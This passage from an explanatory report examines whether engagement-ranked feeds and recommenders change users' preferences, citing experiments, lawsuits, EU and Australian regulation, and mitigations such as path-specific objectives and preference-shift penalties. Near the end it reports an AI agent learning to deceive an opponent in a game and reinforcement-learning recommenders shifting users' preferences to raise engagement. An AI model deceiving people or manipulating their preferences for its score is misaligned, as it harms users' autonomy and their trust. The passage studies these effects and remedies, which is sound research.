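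Each of the 1,256 people took part for ten days in the summer of 2024. The extension left their feeds unchanged for the first three days. In one experiment, it then moved the targeted posts far down the feed, which reduced exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it inserted about 11 extra posts a day, taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

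Afterwards, participants rated their feelings toward the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Reducing exposure made them 2.1 degrees warmer, and increasing it made them 2.5 degrees colder. Northeastern University's account of the version published in *Science* in 2025 gives the same changes, rounded to two degrees in each direction. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to roughly three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties, but a year of such a feed would not necessarily have fifty times the effect of a week.

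The researchers also placed short surveys in the feed itself. People who saw fewer hostile posts reported feeling about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more reported increases of similar size. These differences disappeared by the final survey. The change in feelings about the other party was still there the next day, but the researchers did not measure it after that. An outside expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain warned against generalising from the most heated phase of an election and from people whose feeds already contained a lot of political content.

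Because only the amount of hostile content changed, this experiment gives clearer evidence than the others that such content affects how people feel about their opponents. It doesn't show that engagement ranking caused the effect, since the researchers chose which posts to move. But the audit by Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's engagement ranking amplified hostile political posts, so together the two studies make it plausible that ranking for engagement increases partisan hostility. Gauthier and colleagues found no such increase when they turned the whole algorithm on, perhaps because the algorithm also changed many other things and changed the share of hostile posts by much less than 91%.

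A system scored on engagement gains from making people hostile only if hostile people engage more. In their 2024 preprint, Piccardi and colleagues found that changing how many hostile posts people saw had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, and concluded that any effect is probably small. Hostile political posts also attracted no more engagement than moderate political ones, though political posts attracted more than other posts. But the experiment was too small to settle the question. The repost rate was 1.07% among people who saw more hostile posts and 0.52% in their control group, yet this difference was not statistically significant.

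### Slanted recommendations on YouTube

The theory that YouTube radicalises people has two versions. In the "filter bubble" version, the site keeps recommending videos like those a person has already watched. In the "rabbit hole" version, the videos also become more extreme over time. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested both versions with 8,883 people in four experiments on a website that imitated YouTube.

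In three of the experiments, each person started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose from four recommendations at a time, watching up to five videos. The researchers took the recommendations from YouTube and altered the mix. One group was offered three videos from the same side as the last one they watched and one from the other side, while another group was offered two from each side. In the fourth experiment, people watched either videos of constant intensity or a sequence that grew more extreme.

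The slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had no substantial effect on their political attitudes. The first video did influence people with moderate views, but slanting the recommendations that followed it added little, at least in a single session. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects of long exposure, effects on a small group of susceptible people, or effects of earlier versions of YouTube's algorithm.

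Audits examine what a recommender shows people over longer periods. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023), automated accounts first replayed the viewing histories of real users. Some then followed YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules, and the researchers compared the videos these accounts watched with those the real users went on to choose. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched more moderate videos than the real users did, especially when those users watched a lot of partisan content. When an account with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations soon stopped reflecting that history.

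Liu and colleagues also cite an audit by Muhammad Haroon and others, in which following recommendations led to slightly more extreme videos on average. The two audits differ on the direction of the effect, but neither found a strong push toward extremes. Both measure only exposure, because an automated account has no tastes to change and so cannot show whether a real viewer would choose different videos after months of recommendations.

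### Extra use, habit and self-control

The experiments on Meta's platforms and X suggest that ranking gets people to use a platform more. They may use it more because they like the ranked feed better, because the feed has made them keener on the platform, or because they find it harder to stop. An experiment on phone use offers some evidence about the last two explanations.

In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American smartphone users. For three weeks, they paid a randomly chosen group to spend less time on apps such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Its members cut their use by 56 minutes a day. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less.

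This comes close to directly measuring a change in what people want. Both groups again had the same apps and incentives, yet those who had recently used the apps less now chose to use them less. So ordinary use creates some of the desire for further use, though some of the lasting reduction might have another cause, such as friends getting used to slower replies.

The researchers also gave a separate random group a tool for limiting their own future screen time. Setting limits was optional, but this group used the apps 22 minutes a day less on average. Someone who is happy with how they spend their time has no reason to restrict it in advance, so the result suggests a self-control problem, like that of the users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model who would, on reflection, have stopped earlier. Using an economic model fitted to the results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control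 problems account for 31% of social media use.

A habit therefore helps a system scored on use, because each hour of use today makes further hours more likely. But the experiment did not compare ways of ranking posts. Much of the habit may come from messages from friends or the convenience of a phone, and a chronological feed might be habit-forming too. Luo and colleagues studied a short-video platform where a brief campaign raised use for weeks. The recommendations also changed in that study, so the lasting increase could have come from a different feed rather than a stronger habit.

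### Better matching on Netflix

A platform can also increase use without changing people, by getting better at finding what they already like. Netflix regularly tests improvements to its recommender by keeping a small group of subscribers on an old version. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, analysed one such test of 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. The control group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the treatment group received every improvement Netflix released during the test.

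These were routine technical changes, such as a new model design and different weights for plays, viewing time and thumbs-up ratings. Netflix optimises for such signals as proxies for whether members will keep their subscriptions. The improvements had small but measurable effects:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Plays | +0.62% |
| Different titles played | +1.2% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
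| Share of sessions' first plays that came from recommendations | +0.5% |

For someone who watches two hours a day, 0.37% is about 27 extra seconds. But the gains came from only two months of work on a mature system, and a company can add to them year after year.

Aridor and colleagues explain the increase with a model in which each person has fixed tastes and the recommender has imperfect information about them. When it can't predict well what someone would like, it recommends the biggest hits. A better recommender can identify viewers who would prefer a moderately popular title, so some who would have closed the app find something to watch. The model predicts that recommendations will shift from the hits toward moderately popular titles, and they did. A standard measure of how concentrated recommendations are on a few titles fell by 5.7%, and the same measure for plays fell by 1.2%.

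Netflix's improvements led people to try more titles and spread viewing across more of the catalogue, which differs from what a runaway feedback loop would probably produce. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, recommendations drove people's interests toward extremes, and in Dean and Morgenstern's model, people with similar tastes became more alike. However, *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes earlier research in which recommenders widened what individuals explored while concentrating overall demand on fewer products.

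The evidence on whether people were better off is mixed. Subscribers gave 0.57% more positive ratings in total, and the number of titles they watched for at least 15, 30 or 45 minutes on the first day rose by about 1.3%. But the share of titles that earned a positive rating fell slightly, as did the share that people watched for at least 30 minutes. The shares for 15 and 45 minutes did not change. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the improved recommender may have led people to start extra titles they liked less than their usual choices, which would lower the average even if they liked their usual choices as much as before. They tried to correct for this but could not tell whether the newly chosen titles were better or worse matches.

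All of the researchers worked for Netflix during the project, and their model assumes that tastes do not change. The results fit that assumption but do not test it, because plays from recommendations would have risen in the same way if the new recommender had also made people slightly fonder of the kinds of titles it recommends. The researchers found that the effects on engagement held steady or grew over the 60 days, which is equally compatible with changing tastes and with the steady release of further improvements.

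Netflix could separate the two explanations by ending a test of this kind with a stage that shows both groups the same selection of titles, including new releases neither had seen. If better matching explained the whole increase, the groups should make similar choices, except when following up titles they had discovered earlier. If the recommender had changed their tastes, their choices should differ in other ways too. For now, matching is the simpler explanation, and the existing test shows at least that a rise in engagement is not by itself a sign of manipulation.

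### What a null result can miss

The average effect of a feed can be small even when it affects a few people strongly. Piccardi and colleagues chose their sample sizes to reliably detect shifts of about two degrees in feelings toward the opposing party. If a feed lowered those feelings by 20 degrees in one user in fifty and didn't affect anyone else, the average would fall by 0.4 degrees, and their experiment would probably miss it. A larger experiment might detect that change, but the average wouldn't show whether everyone had changed a little or a few people had changed a lot. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated users, and it behaved badly toward only 2% of them, so this pattern is a realistic concern for any system that adapts to individuals.

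A second problem is that the experiments were short. People use feeds for years, but the longest of these feed experiments lasted three months, and slow effects may be too small to see in that time. That is no reason to assume such effects exist, though, and small effects do not always accumulate. People may get used to hostile posts, for example. In a 2026 study by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues that compared AI systems with expert human persuaders, most of the change in attitudes had faded five to ten months later.

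These experiments also change the feeds of individual users while the rest of the platform stays the same. Milli and colleagues point out that ranking may affect attitudes indirectly by rewarding people who write certain kinds of posts. Suppose politicians learn that insults attract replies and so reach more people, and they begin to insult each other more. Users with chronological feeds see those insults too, so comparing the two groups in the experiment cannot reveal the effect. To detect it, researchers would have to change the ranking for a whole community or country and compare it with others.

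Which outcome the experiments measured may matter most for the argument about manipulation. Nearly all the experiments on feeds measured political attitudes, but politics is a limited part of what most feeds show. Entertainment accounts wrote about half of the posts in X's algorithmic feed. Someone might develop a taste for shorter videos, angrier commentators or gossip without changing their mind about gun control, and a survey of political opinions would not detect the change. What people watch can evidently change without changing what they believe. In one experiment that Liu and colleagues describe, nudges led more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users to watch more balanced news, with no detectable effect on their attitudes.

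*The Diversity Paradox revisited* notes that experiments on real platforms are more realistic than simulations but are limited by short observation periods and restrictive company policies. Simulations can run for any length of time, but researchers program how the simulated users' tastes change. Neither method has yet shown how a real person's tastes respond to years of recommendations.

### Whether an algorithm aimed at a change

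Turning on X's algorithm changed people's opinions, but that change may not have helped the algorithm meet its objective. A system that ranks posts by how many people are likely to respond will promote activists if they attract responses, even if nobody changes their mind after reading the posts. Kenton's adaptation test is whether a system's behaviour depends on its influence. By that test, the change in opinions would be a side effect in this case.

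The change does not closely match Russell's account either. Opinions shifted in one direction, and hostility between liberals and conservatives did not change. If the algorithm had been making people more predictable by making them more extreme, it should have moved liberals to the left as well as conservatives to the right, and probably increased hostility between them. Nobody measured whether the users became easier to predict. They did use X more, but they were seeing a different feed, so the increase doesn't show that the same posts would have engaged them more than before.

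The algorithm may have promoted conservative posts because conservative activists were better at attracting replies, because the most active users leaned conservative, or because the company deliberately favoured such posts. An earlier study of the algorithmic ranking Twitter introduced in 2016 found that it already favoured right-wing content under different owners. This makes it less likely that the later owner's preferences explain everything, but it does not identify the cause.

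Outsiders can measure how a feed affects people, as Gauthier and colleagues did, but the reason it ranks one post above another lies in its objective, its training data and the tests the company used to choose it. A company could investigate this by estimating how much each item changes people's later behaviour, then checking whether, among items equally likely to get the next click, its ranker ranks those with larger effects higher. If it does, the company would still have to find out whether this pattern disappears when training no longer rewards the later behaviour. A ranker that passed this check could still be changing people, but not because the change improved its score.

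## Company metrics, product testing and addictive design

A company can optimise for changes in people even if its ranking algorithm doesn't, because the algorithm is only one part of the product. Staff also set the metrics, design the buttons and notifications, and decide which versions to release. They make many of these decisions by experiment, and a long series of experiments with the same target metric optimises the product for that metric.

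### Product testing as an optimiser

Staff propose a change, such as a brighter notification badge. The company gives it to a random sample of users and compares them with users who still have the old version. If the target metric rises and no other important figure falls too far, everyone gets the new version, which becomes the baseline for the next test. As in reinforcement learning, the process keeps whatever scores well. The gains accumulate, so twenty launches that each add 0.5% raise the metric by about 10%.

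Suppose a video service tests three designs for the end of an episode, with 1,000 sessions for each. In 800 of each design's sessions the viewer wants to watch another episode, and in the other 200 the viewer would rather go to bed.

| Design | Willing viewers who continue | Reluctant viewers who continue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "play next" button | 720 | 20 | 740 |
| Autoplay | 760 | 120 | 880 |
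| Autoplay with a smaller stop button | 760 | 150 | 910 |

The company sees only the total number of plays. Autoplay adds 140, of which 40 come from viewers who wanted another episode and 100 from viewers who didn't. Making the stop button smaller adds another 30, all from viewers who didn't want another episode. The designer may only have wanted a tidier screen, but the company keeps the smaller button because it adds plays, which it does by exploiting weak self-control.

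Kenton's adaptation test distinguishes the two changes. If neither change affected reluctant viewers, autoplay would still win by 40 plays and the company would adopt it, but the smaller button would gain nothing. By this criterion, the testing process adopts the smaller button because of its influence on people, while autoplay's larger effect on reluctant viewers is a side effect.

Unlike most algorithms, the people in this process can foresee why a variant might work, and can refuse to release one that tests well. But good test results can outweigh staff's doubts, as they did when OpenAI released its GPT-4o update.

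### Facebook's 2018 metric

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family, over passive viewing. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, based on internal documents disclosed by former employee Frances Haugen, that Facebook also made the change because it was worried that users were interacting less.

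The new metric gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a substantial comment. It also adjusted the points for how closely the people involved were connected. Without that adjustment, a post with 100 likes would score 100, while one with 20 likes and ten substantial comments would score 320, whether the comments were congratulations or insults.

Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage and sensationalism to attract comments and reactions. One Polish party's posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, and the party attributed the change to the new algorithm. The researchers also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

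The Polish example is weak causal evidence because it relies on the party's own explanation. But it fits the indirect effect that Milli and colleagues warn of, in which ranking changes what politicians write and therefore what everyone reads.

One proposed remedy was to stop giving extra weight to posts that people were likely to reshare in long chains. Facebook did this for posts about civic and health topics in 2020. An employee presented a broader version to Zuckerberg that April. According to her notes, he did not want to launch it if it significantly reduced meaningful social interactions, the metric whose side effects it was meant to remedy.

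The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Facebook had counted an angry-face reaction as five likes. The company's data scientists later confirmed that posts attracting angry faces were especially likely to contain misinformation or toxic content. Facebook reduced the weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity did not fall. The extra weight was apparently not increasing engagement, so Facebook seems to have kept it more out of inattention or caution than for profit.

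Facebook replied that a ranking change had not caused the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, told the Journal that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that the company had a team to find and limit such problems.

The documents show that managers knew about harmful effects and weighed them against the metric, but not that anyone wanted angrier politics. The managers' conduct is closer to Marcia Baron's account of manipulation, in which someone has an aim and is reckless about the means, than to a deliberate plan.

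Some TikTok documents come closer to showing intent. NPR reported their contents in 2024, after Kentucky officials failed to redact a lawsuit properly. TikTok had calculated that people form a habit after watching about 260 videos. It also found that a screen-time reminder reduced teenagers' average use only from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. A project manager wrote that reducing time spent was not the goal, and one measure of the tool's success was whether media coverage improved public trust in TikTok. TikTok said the complaint took quotations out of context. If the quotations are representative, the company understood how users form habits and was not trying to weaken those habits.

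### How infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications hold attention

The DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* describes addictive design as a property of the whole service, arising when interface features, user data and algorithms work together to keep people using it as long as possible. Some features prolong a session, and others start a new one.

Infinite scroll loads new items before the user reaches the bottom of the page, which removes a natural place to stop. Autoplay makes continuing the default, so the user has to decide to stop. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a user with two selves, both features raise the moreishness of the content because they make the impulsive self more likely to go straight on to the next item.

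Notifications bring people back to an app after they have stopped using it. The two-selves model leaves this out because it assumes that the considered self decides when to open the app. If a notification prompts the impulsive self to open it, the return visit is weaker evidence that the person values the service.

Variable rewards are rewards that arrive unpredictably. The psychologist B. F. Skinner found that pigeons pecked fast when food came after an unpredictable number of pecks, and kept pecking long after the food stopped. A feed that mixes dull videos with delightful ones resembles this arrangement. A recommender that cannot predict tastes perfectly will show some dull videos even if nobody intends it to.

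The evidence is better for some of these mechanisms than for others. In an experiment with 76 Netflix users, researchers at the University of Chicago found that turning off autoplay reduced daily viewing and shortened sessions. A 2019 experiment by Nicholas Fitz and colleagues found that people felt better when their phones delivered notifications in three daily batches, but more anxious when they received none. The evidence on variable rewards is strong for laboratory animals, but applying it to feeds relies largely on analogy.

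It is harder to show that these features cause addiction or damage mental health. *Addictive online design* (2026), an evidence review by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats problematic use and risks to well-being as potential results of such design, and covers gaps and disputes in the research. *ADDICT* (Wiesböck, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Vienna's Chamber of Labour, reports that addictive design is associated with compulsive use. This association could also arise because people who already struggle with self-control use these apps more.

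In *Social media addiction and the Digital Services Act*, Mbioh (2026) criticises European law for treating addiction as a mechanical result of particular features. If a feature affects people differently depending on their circumstances, removing it may help some and do little for others. The evidence for habit formation is stronger, and comes from the phone-use experiment by Allcott and colleagues, but a habit is not necessarily an addiction.

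### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the first trial of its kind over social media addiction. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old Californian known in court as Kaley G.M., said that using social media from a young age had led to depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance. Her lawyers blamed infinite scrolling, autoplay, beauty filters and other features, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How the landmark verdict against Meta and YouTube could hit their businesses* (2026). She had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial.

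Jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days. They found that Meta and YouTube had each been negligent in designing or operating their platforms, and that this was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*). They assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, and awarded $3 million in compensation. They then added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube (Daily Journal, *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict*, 2026).

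Meta responded that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Google said the case misunderstood its YouTube service, which it called a streaming platform rather than a social media site. Both companies also relied on Section 230, a US law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

In June, Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected requests from Meta and YouTube to overturn the verdict or hold a new trial. According to Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case*, she wrote that the claims concerned the products' design and that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to base their decision on content. She also found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had caused harm independently of what the plaintiff saw there. Meta appealed in July (Los Angeles Times, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found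 it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube followed within days (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). The appeals could still overturn the result.

The verdict supports the claim that companies competing for engagement can adopt designs that harm people. However, it concerns only one plaintiff, and a civil jury needs to find only that negligence was more likely than not a substantial factor in the harm. The case also differs from Russell's argument because it was about design, while his argument is about how algorithms choose content. Infinite scroll and autoplay could keep someone watching even if an editor chose every video, so the jury could be right even if no algorithm had learned to change its users.

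The case also isn't a clear example of harm that nobody intended. Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial* reported that the punitive damages rested on a finding of "malice, oppression, or fraud". In California law, malice includes knowingly disregarding other people's safety, so the jury could make this finding without concluding that the companies wanted to hurt anyone. But the jury still attributed the harm partly to decisions by people who understood the danger, whereas a testing process can select a harmful feature without anyone understanding why it did better in the tests.

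In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle similar claims by nearly all US states, without admitting wrongdoing. According to Anadolu's *What will change for teens after Meta’s landmark settlement?*, users under 18 will have a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram unless a parent allows more. Most of the apps' features will be unavailable to them between midnight and 6 a.m. by default. Teenagers will be able to choose a chronological feed, but Meta can keep its personalised recommendations.

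A time limit caps the engagement the system can get but does not change what it is scored on. If Meta keeps ranking posts for engagement, it will still gain by making teenagers want to use the full two hours every day. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified against the company, makes a similar objection in Boston 25 News' *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*, comparing the limit to allowing children two hours of alcohol or cigarettes a day.

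### The European Commission's case against TikTok

European regulators have looked more closely at how the recommender works. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create and take reasonable measures to reduce them. On 6 February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the act through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender.

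The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) says that constantly rewarding users with new videos encourages them to keep scrolling and puts them into "autopilot mode". The Commission accuses TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. Users can easily dismiss TikTok's screen-time tools, and parental controls take time and skill to set up. The Commission suggests disabling infinite scroll over time, adding effective breaks and adapting the recommender.

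Some of the studies behind the finding show heavy use without identifying its cause. RTÉ mentions a Danish study in which users as young as eight averaged more than two hours a day on TikTok, and a Polish study in which TikTok was teenagers' most used platform after midnight. Either result could reflect how much children like the videos. The Commission also examined TikTok's internal data, but as of March it had not published its full findings (Verfassungsblog, 2026), so outsiders could not assess that evidence.

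The Commission issued another preliminary finding on 6 November, about "rabbit holes" in TikTok's For You feed. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the feed recommends more of whatever type of content a person interacts with, which can be harmful if the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that regulators want TikTok to stop using viewing time as a metric for recommendations and to give more weight to users' explicit preferences. This would change the feed's objective, whereas the Meta settlement largely leaves the objective unchanged.

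TikTok has rejected both findings, calling the November one "fundamentally inaccurate", and says it gives users direct control over what they see. The company can respond before the Commission makes its final decisions, which could bring fines of up to 6% of TikTok's annual revenue.

Even a final decision against TikTok might not settle whether its algorithm manipulates people, meaning that it exploits their weaknesses to raise its score. A myopic recommender that shows people more of whatever they last watched would produce the same rabbit holes as one that had learned that distressed viewers watch longer, and the act makes platforms responsible for reducing the risk in both cases.

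### Australia's opt-out from algorithmic feeds

The Australian government's draft Digital Duty of Care law, announced on 8 September 2026, would make platforms tell new and existing users that they can choose their default feed. According to NPR's *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out* (2026), users could have personalised recommendations or see only posts from accounts they follow.

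The government introduced the bill to Parliament in October, and the Senate passed it in November after the governing Labor party agreed to let users sue platforms for harm. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reports penalties of A$109 million or up to 5% of global revenue, and says the rules will not take effect for a year. The opposition argues that the bill relies on undefined concepts of harm and threatens freedom of expression.

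The effect of an opt-out depends heavily on how platforms present it. The EU has required one since 2023, but analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* say that platforms made it hard to find. A company could also test many versions of the notice and keep whichever persuaded the most people to stay with the algorithm, using the same optimisation to steer the choice itself. The Australian plan tries to limit this. UA.News' *Australia proposes switch to turn off algorithmic recommendations on social media*, summarising a BBC report, reports that the following-only feed must be no less convenient than the algorithmic one, and that platforms must not change the setting without the user's explicit consent.

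In a survey described in the same article, almost half of Australians said they would turn recommendations off, but about two-thirds of Generation Z said they would keep them. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, has warned that people who opt out may see fewer posts from their friends. The experiments on Meta's platforms and X suggest that opting out is unlikely to change people's political attitudes much in the first few months.

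## Blocking the incentive to influence people

Even with time limits and opt-outs, a feed can still score higher by changing its users. Some researchers have looked for ways to remove this incentive while keeping the objective. Designers can exclude from the score whatever the system gains by changing people, subtract points when it changes them, or train it only on immediate results.

### Delicate states and path-specific objectives

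To reward a feed for giving its users the right preferences, a designer would first have to specify which preferences are right. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes avoiding that task. It calls part of the world a delicate state if it is hard to specify a reward for and if deliberately acting on it can easily cause harm. A person's political beliefs may fit both conditions. The market price of an asset also does, since the law may forbid a trading program from deliberately moving it.

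The remedy starts from a causal diagram, in which arrows run from each thing to whatever it affects. In a simple diagram of a news feed, two routes lead from an item to the score:

- item shown → click on that item
- item shown → reader's tastes → clicks on later items

By Everitt's test, the feed can have an incentive to control the reader's tastes only if a route from its action to its score passes through them. A path-specific objective removes the second route from the calculation. The designer picks a default action, ā, and gives any other action, a, the score

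U(a, Z_ā).

This is the total reward that would follow if a had its usual effects on everything except the delicate state Z, and Z developed as it would have after ā.

The feed in the break-even calculation shows the difference this makes. Over 100 items, it got 10 clicks by serving a reader's present tastes and 12.4 by using the first 20 items, at 0.02 clicks each, to shift them. If the feed is instead scored as if the reader's tastes had never changed, and the unchanged reader would click on only 2% of the items that the changed reader likes, shifting scores 100 × 0.02 = 2. Even if the feed returned to ordinary items after the first 20, it would score only 0.4 + 80 × 0.10 = 8.4, compared with 10 for serving present tastes. Shifting isn't worthwhile over any horizon, because the feed loses clicks during the shift and gets no credit for the later gain.

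The feed can still respond when tastes change. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that earns 10 points for reaching an ice cream quickly and 1 point for arriving after it has started to melt. A person is blocking the short route, and an ordinary agent pushes them into a river to get past. An agent trained on a path-specific objective takes the long route, because its score is calculated as if the person stays on the path whatever the agent does. But if the person ends up in the river anyway, the agent takes the short route. A feed trained like this would adapt to new tastes that a reader picked up elsewhere, and also to tastes that the feed itself had changed by accident.

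### A test in a simulated news recommender

To calculate the score, designers have to estimate how the delicate state would have developed. They can simulate it under a policy they trust, apply a rule for how it usually drifts, or hold it at its present value. Farquhar and colleagues tried all three in a news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had built, where selection among many networks had made users' interests change faster. They treated users' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they thought a feed may fairly win users by serving them well. They applied the path-specific objective to the score used to select networks.

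All three versions slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and training took less than 15% longer. Swapping learners between environments, the remedy Krueger and colleagues had tried, slowed drift at first but eventually increased it.

Users' interests still changed under every version. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed them, and an accurate one changed them faster because it showed each user the same topics more often.

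### The causal model and the choice of delicate states

Drawing a diagram is much harder for a real platform than for a simulation. Designers must decide which variables exist and how they affect one another. They must also observe at least part of the delicate state, which is difficult for beliefs and tastes. Farquhar and colleagues add that experiments alone cannot measure the required effects beyond a single step. For instance, if an item makes someone open the app more often, the extra visits lead to more clicks and also expose the person to more items that change their tastes. An experimenter can't produce one effect without the other, so the calculation needs a simulator or further assumptions about how people respond.

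Designers must also choose which states to treat as delicate, and a bad choice can make a system worse. In the clickbait example, a feed that plans ahead shows ordinary items to keep the reader's trust. If its designers treat trust as delicate, the path-specific objective scores every item as if the reader still trusted the feed, which removes the incentive to protect that trust as well as the incentive to exploit it. Clickbait then always scores 0.14, against 0.10 for ordinary items, so the feed shows only clickbait. Its calculated score over 100 items is 14 clicks, but it actually gets about 6.

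Helpful influence can disappear in the same way. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested path-specific objectives in two small games. In the first, a player who is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise chooses whether to defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees the choice decides whether to attack. Without any remedy, the player learned to defend even when weak, which deceived the opponent. When the researchers removed the player's influence on the opponent from its training, it learned to defend only when strong.

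In the second game, the player could score only by telling a partner something the partner did not know. When its influence on the partner was removed, the player learned nothing. Sahbane and colleagues got better results in this game with shielding, which checks each improved policy for deception before the player adopts it. Their check covered every possible situation, which is feasible in a game with only a few situations but probably not in a conversation.

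### Removing an incentive without preventing the effect

A path-specific objective makes a system indifferent to its influence on people, but the system can still influence them. For example, the myopic feed that favoured topic A would make the same choices if it were scored as though the user's tastes did not change, and the user would end up just as devoted to A.

An assistant can also change someone's preferences when it is scored on the preferences they would have had without it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Derek, who dreams of being a poet but would never pursue it without encouragement. An assistant scored this way encourages him to become one. He then finds that he hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because, without its influence, he would still want to be a poet.

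Taking away the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but stays shut under random fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already withstand pressure from many directions, though they admit that stability is hard to prove. But people's opinions shifted after they turned on X's algorithm, which suggests that political opinions may be less stable than they suggest. Farquhar and colleagues also note that stability would clearly fail if the content that most interests someone happened to be the content that would radicalise them.

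### Predicting preference shifts and penalising them

The alternative is to measure how a recommender changes people and make it pay for the changes. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose doing this before a company releases a new policy. Stuart Russell is one of the authors. The method has four steps:

1. Train a model on past records of what the recommender showed people and what they picked. From a person's history, the model estimates their current preferences and predicts their next choice.
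2. Let the new policy recommend items to this simulated person, add the simulated choice to the history, and repeat. This shows how the person's preferences would change under a policy that nobody has yet used.
3. Compare these preferences with a trusted alternative, such as the preferences the person started with or those they would have developed under a recommender that picks items at random.
4. Train the new policy in the simulation, with a penalty for moving people away from the trusted preferences.

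The random recommender stands in for having no recommender, and Carroll and colleagues call preference changes under it "natural preference shifts". Deciding whether to trust those shifts is partly a value judgement. Earlier recommenders have also already shaped existing users' preferences, so the researchers describe a way to estimate what people wanted at the start and how those preferences would have changed under another policy.

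The distance between the two sets of preferences is

D = Σ_t E[x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^safe].

Here x_t is the item the person picks at step t under the new policy, u_t is their preferences at that step, and u_t^safe is the trusted preferences. Multiplying an item by a set of preferences gives the item's value to someone with those preferences. If a person picks ten items that are worth 0.8 each to them but would have been worth 0.3 each under the trusted preferences, D is 5. The recommender has then changed the person so that they value these items far more than they otherwise would have.

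Suppose the designer subtracts a third of the distance from the starting preferences and a third of the distance from the random-recommender preferences. Most of the engagement terms cancel, leaving

⅓ (value to the person now + value under starting preferences + value under random-recommender preferences).

The penalised policy therefore scores well when its recommendations would satisfy all three versions of the person. If they satisfy only the version the policy has created, it earns at most a third of the credit.

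### The simulated result and its assumptions

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who gradually adopt preferences that are convenient given what the recommender shows them. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, so a far-sighted policy could gain by moving people toward those tastes. The table gives average totals for policies trained and evaluated with full knowledge of how the users change.

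| Value of the chosen items | Myopic policy | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the person now | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Under starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under random-recommender preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

On the sum, the ordinary reinforcement-learning policy scored 35% worse than the myopic one, which scored 40% worse than the penalised one. The penalised policy leads partly because the researchers trained it to maximise this sum. The separate rows are more informative. Ordinary reinforcement learning got the most engagement by changing people's preferences so that they valued items they would, on average, have slightly disliked before. The penalty prevented that but reduced engagement by about 30%.

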